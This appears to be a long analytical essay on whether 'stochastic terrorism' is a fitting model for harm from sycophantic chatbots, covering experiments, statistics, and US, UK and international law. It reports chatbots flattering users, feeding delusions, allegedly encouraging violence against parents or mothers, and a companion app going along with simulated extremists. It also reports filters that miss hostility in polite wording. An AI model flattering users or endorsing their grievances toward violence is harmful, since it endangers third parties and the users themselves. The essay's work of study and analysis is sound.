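Everyone who watched Glenn Beck on a given evening heard the same words about the same people. A chatbot writes each user a different text in response to what they have just typed. Experiments suggest that this tailoring makes the text somewhat more persuasive. It also affects who gets hurt, which way users' views shift, who else can listen, and how much the speaker learns about the listener. Some of these changes make stochastic terrorism a worse model for chatbots, while others leave its central claim, that attacks become more frequent, as plausible as before.

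### Harm without a common target

An agreeable chatbot takes its targets from its users, so the harm could fall on almost anyone. In the cases Allen collects, Chail targeted Queen Elizabeth II and Soelberg killed his mother. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with a long history of mental illness, came to believe that OpenAI had murdered "Juliet", a ChatGPT persona he was deeply attached to. Police shot him dead after he wielded a knife. A lawsuit filed in Texas in December 2024 alleges that a Character.ai chatbot suggested to a 17-year-old that killing his parents would be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time.

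"Terrorism" is a poor word for this. Angove gives one good reason to keep it for the original cases. Attacks on a demonised group frighten its other members into silence or conformity, and the people who inspire the attacks plausibly want that. Scattered attacks can't have this effect, because the victims don't belong to a common group. A landlord who reads that a stranger killed their own mother has no reason to think that landlords are in danger.

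Angove leans towards the term "stochastic violence", but it fits only a little better, because Angove uses it for violence that grows out of propaganda against particular groups. "Diffuse harm" covers suicide as well as attacks on relatives, strangers and institutions, and it implies nothing about motive. But it could equally describe the harm from bad tax advice, so anyone who uses the term has to specify which harmful acts they expect to become more common.

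Influences other than chatbots can also lack a common target. Allen also describes "nihilistic violent extremism", in which attackers want destruction and notoriety but have no coherent cause. Online communities were encouraging this kind of extremism before chatbots became popular.

Chatbots could raise the rate of attacks even if the attacks had no common target, but the increase would be much harder to detect. Suppose chatbots caused 100 extra attacks a year. If all of them struck one minority that normally suffered 100, the number would double, a rise of ten standard deviations. If they were scattered across all targets, which normally suffered 1,000 in total, the rise would be about three standard deviations, and the effects of a recession could easily hide it.

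### Pushing people apart

A hostile broadcast mostly pushes its audience in one direction, though there are exceptions, such as the Nazi radio programmes that seem to have reduced denunciations in places where antisemitism had been low. But a chatbot that agrees with everyone routinely pushes people in opposite directions, so their average view may not move at all, as happened with Chandra and colleagues' simulated users.

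Rare acts can become more common even if the average stays the same. In the earlier bell-curve example, people act if their willingness is more than 4.75 standard deviations above the average, which is true of about one person in a million. Suppose everyone moves 2 per cent further from the average. The standard deviation grows by 2 per cent, so the threshold is now only 4.75 / 1.02, or about 4.66, standard deviations above the average. About 58 per cent more people exceed it, so 1,000 attackers become about 1,580. People at the other end of the curve become 2 per cent more peaceful, but this prevents no attacks because they were never going to attack anyone.

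Climate scientists know this effect well. *An Introduction to Trends in Extreme Weather and Climate Events* (Meehl, Karl and colleagues, 2000) explains that adding one degree to the standard deviation of temperature changes the frequency of extreme heat more than adding one degree to the average does. This holds for any extreme more than one standard deviation from the average, and the difference grows as the extreme gets further from the average. Widening the spread by 2 per cent moves a person who is 4.75 standard deviations from the average nearly 0.1 standard deviations further out, almost twice the shift in the average assumed in the earlier example.

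The size of the effect still depends on the shape of the curve, though less than before. The table uses the same three distributions as the earlier example, with each threshold set so that one person in a million starts above it.

| Assumed distribution | Rise in attackers if the spread grows by 2% | Rise if the average grows by 0.05 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58% | 28% |
| Laplace (exponential tail) | 29% | 7% |
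| Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom (power-law tail) | 6% | 0.25% |

However, widening the spread by even 2 per cent would take a typical push of about 0.2 standard deviations if conversations pushed people up or down at random, regardless of where they started. A smaller effect would be enough only if the chatbot mainly moved people who were already far from the average further away from it.

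The best test of whether chatbots push people apart found the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much of a payment to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before some decisions and to nobody before the others.

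The chatbot was sycophantic, and 62 per cent of the considerations it raised favoured the side the participant already leaned towards. Yet the conversations brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, reducing the gap between them by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand, 82 per cent expected the gap to grow.

Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learned something from the chatbot and allowed for its bias. The gap closed more when the chatbot stated more facts and raised more opposing arguments, and among people who used AI at least weekly, who may have been more used to flattery. This fits Chandra and colleagues' simulation, in which users who knew about sycophancy were harder to mislead.

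If chatbots have the same effect on willingness to attack, they could prevent a lot of violence. In the bell-curve example, a spread 2 per cent narrower would mean about 38 per cent fewer attackers. But a chatbot can supply relevant facts for a decision about investing, whereas it hears only one side of a story about a former employer. Conlon and Schwardmann also measured the gap between two large groups, and that gap could shrink even if a handful of people became much more extreme.

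Other experiments are less reassuring. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed either policy proposals or, in the control group, travel with one of six language models. Among those who discussed policy, the standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. The standard deviation on such a scale can't exceed 5, so this is a rise of at least 2 per cent, as large as the one in the example. However, the difference from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

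*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the attitude shifts came from chatbots told to be especially sycophantic or to disagree, and standard models had no effect.

A chatbot can apparently push people's views further apart if it is agreeable enough, but ordinary chatbots probably don't do this on most subjects. Personal grievances may be an exception, but nobody seems to have run the same test on that subject.

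### Conversations that outsiders cannot hear

Critics could count Beck's 29 attacks on the Tides Foundation because he made them on television. The foundation could answer him or hire guards, and a viewer's brother could hear the same programme and argue with it. Public rebuttals often fail to reach the people who most need them, but a private conversation gives outsiders no chance to try. Nobody could do any of this for Soelberg's mother unless her son showed them his chats.

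The absence of other people may itself matter. Hewitt and colleagues compared their results with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material and discusses it in small groups. Those discussions had brought opinions on the same questions closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have been more sycophantic than fellow citizens with opposing views would be.

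Outsiders can still study a chatbot's general tendencies without reading anyone's conversations. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, and every model gave more reasons for the user's leaning than against it. They found no trend towards more sycophancy since 2024. Such a test covers only the first reply to a stranger, and a chatbot might behave differently after months of conversation with a user it has stored memories about.

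Outsiders can measure how harmful such conversations might be, but it is harder to learn how many people have them. *Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines* describes simulated conversations with Ourdream AI, a companion app, partly because companies don't share their usage statistics. The missing data makes the comparison with stochastic terrorism harder to test but doesn't show that it is wrong.

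### A speaker that gets replies

Beck had never heard of Byron Williams, so he could not have noticed that Williams was becoming dangerous or said anything to stop him. A chatbot receives everything its user types, so it sometimes has the chance to do both.

The comparison with stochastic terrorism almost completely stops applying if a user reveals a plan, as Chail did. The chatbot can then try to calm him, challenge his reasoning or refer him to someone who can help. The comparison still applies if users only complain, but the chatbot can reply to all of them in a way that makes violence less likely, which a broadcaster who wants an angry audience would not do.

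*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that polarisation fell when people talked to a chatbot from their own political side that unexpectedly disagreed with them. The paper adds the caveat that users may not prefer such conversations. Users who can switch to a more agreeable chatbot might do so.

How a chatbot challenges a user probably matters too. In the Ourdream simulations, the app usually pushed back against a user playing an "incel", a man who blames women for his lack of a sexual relationship, but it sometimes sneered at him while doing so. The article reports that in 12 per cent of the cases where the app discouraged a user, its reply was hostile enough to risk feeding the grievance. No real users took part, so the risk is only a guess, though a sensible one.

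### One change for every user

A broadcaster who stops talking can't take back what others have already repeated, but an AI developer can change a model's disposition for every user within a day or two, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update.

Even a small change to a chatbot's instructions may be enough to change how it affects people's views. Conlon and Schwardmann made a second version of their chatbot, with the same underlying models, by adding an instruction to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". This raised the share of supporting considerations from 62 to 77 per cent and stopped the chatbot from bringing people closer together, though the chatbot didn't push them apart compared with having no conversation.

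The same experiment suggests that developers could avoid extra sycophancy without losing users. Participants rated the more agreeable version as slightly less useful and less enjoyable. This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that participants preferred endorsement, but the alternative in that study was criticism. People may like some agreement but see no value in more.

Developers can't update private copies of open models, which anyone can download and run. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the think tank CSIS, counted 368,944 text-generation models on the sharing site Hugging Face in May 2026, though most probably have few users. Central control makes harm from the largest chatbots easier to reduce than harm from a broadcast, but it has no bearing on whether the harm exists.

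### A million advisers with one habit

A defender of the comparison could reply that only the wording is tailored. The model's underlying disposition is the same for everyone, so the developer is broadcasting that disposition rather than a particular message.

Suppose a million human advisers who have never met each talk privately to a thousand clients a year. No two clients hear the same words, but the advisers all tend to agree when a client blames somebody else. Suppose also that this habit leads each adviser to cause, on average, one extra attack every 100,000 years. Any one of them could retire after a long career with almost no chance of having caused an attack, but together they would cause an average of ten a year.

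The defender is therefore right about rates. Expected attacks add up across advisers just as they do across the viewers of a television programme, whether or not the advisers use the same words.

Whether the advisers are comparable to Beck depends on whether their shared habit includes a target. If they had all learned the habit at one college, we would say that the college had trained them badly, and the comparison would still be odd. It would be a good one if the college had taught them to blame immigrants for whatever clients complained about, even though the words would still be tailored and the conversations private. A client who had lost his job would hear that immigrants had taken it, and a client whose rent had gone up would hear that immigrants had driven up demand. Gab's Arya resembles the advisers taught to blame immigrants, while an ordinary assistant resembles those whose habit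 has no target.

The example also shows a drawback of relying on a single model. A client who asked for a second opinion might hear the other side if the advisers had different habits, but a second opinion is worth much less when they all agree too readily with the client. Asking a rival chatbot may not solve this problem, since all 102 models in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison favoured the user's leaning, although most did so less than the chatbot in their experiment.

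A real chatbot's disposition may be less uniform than the advisers' habit. The Ourdream simulations covered seven kinds of extremist, and the author scored each conversation from −1 (the chatbot pushed back) to 5 (it went along with the user all the way to explicit violence). Conversations with accelerationists, who want to hasten society's collapse, averaged 3.3 and those with Islamists 3.2, while those with incels and the far right both averaged −0.8. The author suggests that safety filters catch familiar slurs and threats but miss the same hostility in more respectable language.

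Each average comes from only nine conversations on one app, so the ranking could easily change. But if the pattern is real, a chatbot could favour some hatreds over others even if no one chose which ones. The harm would then be less scattered, and the comparison with a broadcast would fit somewhat better.

### Advertisements, feeds and recruiters

Speakers were tailoring their messages long before chatbots. The table compares some of the ways they do it.

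| Form | What differs between people | Who chooses the target | What feedback the speaker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | Nothing | The broadcaster | Ratings and shares |
| Targeted advertisement | Which prepared version they see | The advertiser | Clicks and purchases |
| Recommendation system | Which existing posts they see | Whoever wrote the posts | What each user watches or clicks |
| Human recruiter | Most of what the recruiter says | The recruiter's movement | The person's replies |
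| General-purpose chatbot | Every reply | Usually the user | The user's messages |

Targeted advertising shows that tailoring alone doesn't rule out stochastic terrorism. *Microtargeting Unmasked* (Lindsay, Brown and colleagues, 2023), a report from Arizona State University's Threatcasting Lab, includes tailoring in its definition of stochastic terrorism. Microtargeting means using personal data to write very specific messages for particular kinds of people. In the report's version of stochastic terrorism, an enemy sends such messages to vulnerable groups in the hope that some unknown recipient will volunteer to attack an important person the enemy has picked in advance.

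The report is a scenario exercise sponsored by the US Secret Service and the Army Cyber Institute. Participants spent two days in November 2022 inventing more than 30 possible threats. In one story, enemies use an app to make a former warehouse worker with brain and eye implants see a faked child abduction. His recording draws an armed crowd to a summit. Such stories can help officials prepare for an attack nobody has tried, but they don't show how likely it is.

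The report includes one real case in which a single source pushed people in opposite directions. Before the 2016 election, Russia's Internet Research Agency used rival Facebook groups to organise protests both against and in defence of a Houston mosque, because it wanted the two groups to confront each other. An agreeable chatbot might also encourage both sides of a quarrel, but without anyone planning it, and its users don't usually know that the other side has been encouraged too.

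The system most similar to an ordinary chatbot is a recommendation system, which decides what appears in a social media feed. Both follow each user's interests without having a message of their own, and a developer can change either one for everyone at once. But a recommendation system mostly selects posts that people have written and that others can also read, so a hostile post still has an author. A chatbot can produce a new justification for a grudge that nobody else has written about.

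Human recruiters tailor their messages most fully, because they can listen for weeks and respond to each doubt. CSIS notes that radicalisation has often depended on friends, relatives and recruiters, and that a chatbot could act as a mentor or confidant. An ordinary assistant differs from a recruiter, though, in that it can talk with far more people and isn't designed to get them to join anything. CSIS also warns against simple claims about causes, since most isolated people never become terrorists and most propaganda fails.

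### Models that may fit better

Stochastic terrorism is a reasonable model for a chatbot whose makers gave it a target, as Gab did. Some older ideas seem to be better models for the harm that ordinary chatbots might do.

The idea of a defective product fits harm caused by a fault that engineers can identify and remove. The flattery that the GPT-4o update added is one example, and the assignment that Gemini allegedly gave Jonathan Gavalas would be another.

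Ourdream is a less obvious case. About 28 per cent of the simulated conversations reached explicit violence without effective discouragement, and the app's filters usually activated late. The article argues that this results from the purpose of companion apps, which is to please users and keep them talking, rather than from a glitch. If so, fixing it would mean changing the design, which would make the product less attractive to some customers.

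A poor counsellor is a better comparison for long conversations in which a user reveals a lot. Soelberg told ChatGPT that his mother was trying to poison him, and a competent listener would have questioned this and urged him to get help. The comparison doesn't require a hostile message or a common target. It also covers failures to act, such as not challenging a delusion, which stochastic terrorism hardly addresses. Its main weakness is scale, because a counsellor has perhaps a few dozen clients and can worry about each of them, while a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, most of whom never asked for counselling.

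An environmental exposure such as lead is probably the best comparison for very small effects on very large numbers of people. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk, a principle that *Distribution of Major Health Risks* applies to heart disease and stroke. *Beyond Uncertainty Factors* (Schmidt, 2013) describes a calculation in which a five-point fall in average IQ, as might follow widespread exposure to lead, raises the number of people scoring below 70 by more than half. Doctors usually can't tell which of those people would have scored higher without the lead, but governments can still remove it from petrol.

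This model also works for broadcasts. *Incitement, genocide, genocidal terror, and the upstream role of indoctrination* uses Rose's ideas to argue that hateful indoctrination moves a whole population closer to its most violent members, so countermeasures should reach everyone exposed. Lindsay and colleagues similarly recommend treating randomised targeting more like an epidemic than a spying operation, with containment, careful tracing of sources and public education. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to slightly improve every reply to a grievance, without waiting to find out which users are dangerous.

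Rose's version assumes that the whole distribution shifts without changing its spread. That isn't always true of health, and it may not be true of chatbots. *Change in the Body Mass Index Distribution for Women*, which used surveys from 37 low- and middle-income countries, found that as average weight rose, the heaviest women gained the most and the lightest hardly changed. An agreeable chatbot might likewise barely affect contented users but strongly affect those who arrive with a grudge. A developer who looked only at the average user would then miss most of the harm.

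## Responsibility when no one gave an instruction

A government can ban leaded petrol without identifying any child it harmed, but courts mostly need a defendant who did something wrong and a victim who can show that the wrong caused a particular injury. Both are hard to find when an AI's output didn't instruct anyone to cause harm, and criminal law is the area of law least likely to help.

### Incitement and its limits

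Ohio convicted a Ku Klux Klan leader of advocating violence after he talked at a filmed rally about taking revenge on the government. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the leading American case on incitement, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that a state may punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they mean to produce "imminent lawless action" and are likely to succeed.

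Most stochastic terrorism fails every part of this test. The test requires more than recklessness, so it protects a speaker with only "soft intent". Violence is not a likely result of a broadcast if one listener in a million acts on it, and it is seldom imminent. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), a civil rights leader had warned that boycott-breakers would have their necks broken. The Supreme Court still held that the First Amendment protected the speech, partly because the violence came weeks or months later. Repetition doesn't help prosecutors much, because lawful replies don't become unlawful when there are many of them.

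Even the "assignment" that Gemini allegedly gave Jonathan Gavalas, which named a place and a target, would probably not be incitement, because nobody at Google meant him to go there.

International law makes a similar distinction. In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for Rwanda convicted Ferdinand Nahimana, a founder of the radio station RTLM, of direct and public incitement to genocide. On appeal, the judges upheld the conviction only for broadcasts after April 6, 1994, when the genocide began. They were not satisfied that the demonising broadcasts of earlier months, which are the closest to stochastic terrorism, were direct incitement.

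### Britain's wider offence

British law goes further. The Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to publish a statement that a reasonable person would take as direct or indirect encouragement of terrorism, if the publisher intends that effect or is reckless about it. Glorifying past attacks can count as indirect encouragement. Prosecutors don't have to show that an attack was imminent, or that the statement encouraged anyone.

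A demagogue who spoke of a duty to destroy infidels could well be guilty of this offence. A chatbot's developer is a much less likely defendant. British law treats an attack as terrorism only if it is meant to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, which excludes most attacks on mothers and landlords, and a private reply to one user may not count as publishing to the public. Jonathan Hall, writing as the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, raised the more basic difficulty of identifying a human responsible for what a chatbot generates. Irish Examiner's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots* quotes Hall as writing that "only human beings can commit terrorism offences".

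*The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) considers seven kinds of harm that terrorists might do with generative AI and whether existing law covers them. One proposal, according to the John O'Groat Journal, was to ban creating or possessing computer programs designed to stir up racial or religious hatred. The ban might cover a chatbot like Gab's Arya, depending on what its makers intended, but the word "designed" would exclude an ordinary assistant whose training made it so agreeable that it endorses a user's hatred.

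Hall was also cautious about the evidence. Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’* takes its headline from Hall's view of the threat from AI propaganda and attack planning, without more evidence of use in practice. Allen's five cases of extremists using AI to plan attacks soon made the phrase look like an understatement of the threat from planning, though it still reasonably describes the evidence on propaganda.

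### Why victims sue over design

Plaintiffs can avoid the problem of intent by bringing civil claims. For negligence, they must show that a company failed to take reasonable care. In product liability, they must show that a product was more dangerous than it should have been (a design defect) or that the company didn't tell people about the risk (a failure to warn). In an early example described by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who killed himself, alleges that negligence and unsafe design led ChatGPT to encourage him to cut himself off from other people.

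These theories suit claims about sycophancy well, because the alleged fault lies in the model's general disposition. They also suit victims who never used the product. The complaint from Suzanne Adams's estate, quoted by Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), describes her as "an innocent third party who never used ChatGPT". California has allowed bystanders to sue over defective products since 1969, when its Supreme Court sided with people hit by someone else's faulty car.

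The table shows the last reported step in each of the suits over Gavalas, Soelberg and Gates.

| Suit | Main claims | Company's response | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gavalas's father against Google | Wrongful death, defective design, negligence | The chats were role-play, and Gemini referred him to a crisis line | Google asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026 |
| Adams's estate against OpenAI and Microsoft, in state court | ChatGPT fed Soelberg's delusions about his mother and failed to direct him to help | OpenAI said it would review the filings and was improving its responses to distress | A judge grouped it with 12 other suits in January 2026 |
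| Soelberg's own estate against OpenAI, in federal court | Wrongful death, negligent design | The state case already covers the deaths | A judge refused to dismiss or pause it in April 2026 |
| James Gates against OpenAI and Sam Altman | Nine claims based on ChatGPT's alleged help with a poisoning plan | OpenAI banned the user and gave police information | Filed in November 2026 |

No court has decided whether a chatbot caused any of these deaths or injuries. The April ruling in the Soelberg case was procedural. Judge Richard Seeborg found that the state case would not resolve every claim in the federal one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Late in the year, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described the families in the San Francisco cases as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

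Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains that the state cases all arise from GPT-4o and raise common questions of law and fact. If the alleged fault is a disposition the model showed in every case, every family's lawyers need the same evidence about how OpenAI trained and tested it, and grouping the cases in a single proceeding lets them seek that evidence together. They would still have to show separately what the model did to each user.

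### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

Chatbot companies have argued in pending cases that their products' output is protected speech that falls outside product liability law, according to the Daily Pioneer. If judges agree, they could apply the *Brandenburg* test to these cases, as some American courts have done with negligence claims.

California courts reached different results in two cases where a broadcaster was sued over harm it had not told anyone to cause. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road, and that driver died. The station had not told anyone to speed, but the state's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against it because reckless driving was a foreseeable result of the contest. In *Olivia N. v. NBC*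 (1981), a girl said that her attackers had copied a scene in a television film. An appeals court rejected her negligence claim because the film had not incited the attack. Families suing a chatbot company would want a court to follow *Weirum*, while the company would want it to follow *Olivia N.*

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major test of chatbot liability. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became attached to a Character.AI chatbot and killed himself. In its motion to dismiss, reproduced in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company compared the suit to failed cases about music, films and video games, and argued that product liability does not apply to a service.

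In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words assembled by a language model should qualify. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law stress that the ruling also kept Google and Character.AI's founders in the case.

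This victory was smaller than it sounds, because Conway left the speech question open and one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. FIRE, a free-speech group, asked for an early appeal on that question in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 before an appeals court could answer it.

The question has since come up in the case of Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of the Florida State University shooting. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, died in the attack, is suing OpenAI. She told the court in October 2026 that the First Amendment does not protect the company from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

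Judges may find it hard to separate design from speech when the alleged defect is sycophancy, because fixing it, unlike fixing a car's brakes, necessarily changes what the product says. The users' right to receive information also matters, even if a model has no rights of its own. On the other hand, a developer that trains a model to earn higher ratings has not obviously expressed an opinion about the people its model discusses. Courts could reasonably allow claims about how a company trained and tested its model while rejecting claims that a particular idea was too dangerous to publish.

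### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) usually protects American websites from lawsuits over what their users post. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The protection does not cover content that the service helped to create or develop.

A chatbot's reply looks very much like the company's own content. Joshi's lawyers argue this, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. They say that ChatGPT reasons and communicates with users and is not a "passive repository" of other people's information. Developers could reply, as the law firm Houston Harbaugh outlines, that a model draws on existing text much as a search engine does.

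Early rulings favour the plaintiffs. In *Bouck v. Meta*, a suit over scam advertisements, a court accepted that text and images chosen by Meta's AI tool could plausibly be Meta's own creation. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, call the conclusion unprecedented. Another firm, Quinn Emanuel, finds that courts have tended to let claims about the design of AI systems proceed without discussing Section 230. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 in *Garcia*.

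Google also failed in July 2026 to get out of a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements its AI had generated about him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A defamation claim is much easier to bring than a claim over non-directive output, because the false statement is itself the injury and the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that it drove a third person to violence.

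Sycophancy gives the companies one of their better arguments under Section 230. If a chatbot only repeats a user's suspicion, the company can say that the information came from the user. But the argument weakens with each reason the chatbot adds, and those reasons would also make the reply more persuasive.

### Tumbler Ridge and what OpenAI knew

A negligence claim also depends on whether the company could have foreseen the harm. In the Florida State case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) similarly argues that ChatGPT gave neutral answers to questions that were not obviously murderous. OpenAI has a harder time arguing that it could not have foreseen the harm in Tumbler Ridge,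 British Columbia.

On February 10, 2026, according to police, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school before killing herself. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*, says that OpenAI first flagged Van Rootselaar's conversations about gun violence in June 2025.

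OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. After the shooting, it said that it contacted police only about a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, and that her messages had not met this standard. The province sued in September 2026, alleging, based on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, that members of the safety team recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. Teachers, students and a principal who survived the attack have also sued, alleging a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026).

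The staff could have recommended a report even if the messages fell below OpenAI's threshold, so the dispute may be about whether the threshold was reasonable. Outsiders can't judge this without the messages. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

OpenAI changed its rules within weeks. It told the Canadian government that it would now consider reporting a user even if they had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it had set up a direct contact with the Canadian police. It said it would have reported Van Rootselaar's account under the new rules. It also disclosed that she had opened a second account after it banned the first.

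It is easier to claim that an attack was foreseeable after it has happened. If OpenAI's staff had seen 5,000 similar accounts that summer and only one user went on to kill, the chance that any given user would do so was one in 5,000. That risk may still have justified calling the police, but staff would not have known that a particular user would commit a massacre. A call might not have prevented the attack, either. Police had already visited the home over mental health concerns and had once taken guns away, which they later returned. They might have acted on a report, or they might have filed it and done nothing more.

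Tumbler Ridge fits the model of stochastic terrorism poorly. The shooter allegedly used ChatGPT for tactical advice, and the main complaint is that OpenAI had noticed a particular dangerous person and did not warn anyone. Soelberg's published chats contained no plan that OpenAI could have noticed. A duty to warn is therefore most useful when a company can identify a specific threat, which is where the stochastic model fits worst.

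### The costs of telling the police

The best-known duty to warn comes from psychotherapy. In 1969 a patient at the University of California told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

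The duty rests on the special relationship between therapist and patient, which would be hard to extend to a developer and hundreds of millions of users. Therapists also know their patients and can ask what they meant. If the duty did apply to chatbots, Chail's stated plan to kill the Queen would have triggered it, but Soelberg's fear of his mother probably would not have.

A lower threshold for reporting would flag more future attackers and many more innocent people. The detector in the earlier invented example flagged about a million harmless users along with 900 future attackers. If police spent ten hours on each report, they would need more than 5,000 full-time officers. Human reviewers could narrow the list a lot, but they would miss some attackers and would have to read many private conversations.

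*OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) describes the case as a conflict between reporting threats and protecting users' confidentiality. Confidentiality can also protect other people. A man who expects his chatbot to report him may stop talking about his anger, which removes a chance to calm him down or catch him. A visit from armed police can be dangerous to someone in a mental health crisis, as Alex Taylor's death shows. A company that reports users to the police in Canada will also face pressure to do the same in countries that treat dissent as terrorism.

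These drawbacks are a good reason for a high threshold for calling the police, but they don't justify doing nothing below it. A company could have a trained person review the conversation, suspend the account and look for new ones opened by the same user, or offer the user help. It has less excuse for inaction once a potential victim comes forward. In the stalking case, the woman alleges that OpenAI knew her ex-boyfriend was dangerous. A judge ordered the company in April 2026 to keep his account locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was meant to prevent future harm, so she did not first have to prove that ChatGPT had caused the past harassment.

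### Raising the rate and causing this attack

Victims who want damages have to prove causation, which American courts often divide into two questions. General causation is whether a product can cause a kind of harm, or raises its rate. Specific causation is whether the product caused this plaintiff's injury. The plaintiff has to show that both kinds of causation are more likely than not.

If statistics are the only evidence of specific causation, this standard roughly requires a doubled risk, because the probability of causation exceeds one half only when the relative risk exceeds 2. A federal appeals court applied this reasoning in 1995 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about a morning-sickness drug and birth defects. Some courts have not required a doubled risk when the plaintiff has other evidence, such as an examination that rules out other causes.

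The rule gives strange results near the 50 per cent threshold. If a group would commit 100 attacks without a chatbot and the chatbot raises the number to 190, it has caused 90 attacks. But the probability that it caused any particular attack is only 47 per cent, so all 190 victims lose their claims. If it raises the number to 210, the probability is 52 per cent and all 210 victims win, including 100 whose attackers would have struck anyway. In the earlier example, where the chatbot causes ten of 510 attacks, no victim would win.

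Real lawsuits have transcripts as well as statistics. A transcript can raise the probability that the chatbot caused the harm well above the group average, as it might for Gavalas, who allegedly heard about the truck from Gemini. It can also lower that probability by showing that a user had settled on an attack before the chatbot said anything relevant. Non-directive confirmation is the hardest kind of output to assess this way, because the user brought the grievance and might have acted on it regardless. California juries ask whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. That test allows for several causes, so Soelberg's drinking and earlier suicide attempts would not automatically defeat a claim. But a claim generally fails if the same killing would have happened without ChatGPT.

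The companies also deny direct responsibility for crimes that users commit. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to blame one party for another's deliberate crime unless the crime was foreseeable. When a small increase in risk is spread across a large population, it is almost impossible for a company to foresee a particular crime, even if it can foresee the total number of crimes quite well.

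### Harm without a successful claimant

One way to fill the gap is to pay victims in proportion to the probability that the developer caused their harm. Suppose each attack in the earlier example does $10 million of harm. Each of the 510 victims would receive about $196,000, and the developer would pay $100 million in total, the cost of the ten attacks it caused. Courts have done something similar when the doubt was about which company to blame. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California let women harmed by a drug called DES recover from its makers by market share, because they could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. But the women had to show that DES had harmed them, and victims of a small increase in risk cannot show the equivalent.

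A levy would be cheaper than 510 lawsuits. With a billion users, $100 million a year is ten cents per user. The United States already taxes vaccines, usually at 75 cents per dose for each disease they prevent, and uses the money to compensate people for certain injuries without proof of fault. A flat levy would give developers no reason to improve their chatbots, though, and nobody knows the right amount. Tying the levy to a sycophancy test would create an incentive, but developers might then train their models to pass the test.

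Lawmakers can require safeguards without waiting for a victim to prove anything. California's companion chatbot law, which took effect in 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes a suit that relies on it as well as on claims of negligence and defective design. The law mainly addresses self-harm. A similar rule for violence could require a chatbot to challenge unsupported accusations, but it would raise the First Amendment problem again, because the government would be telling companies what their chatbots should say.

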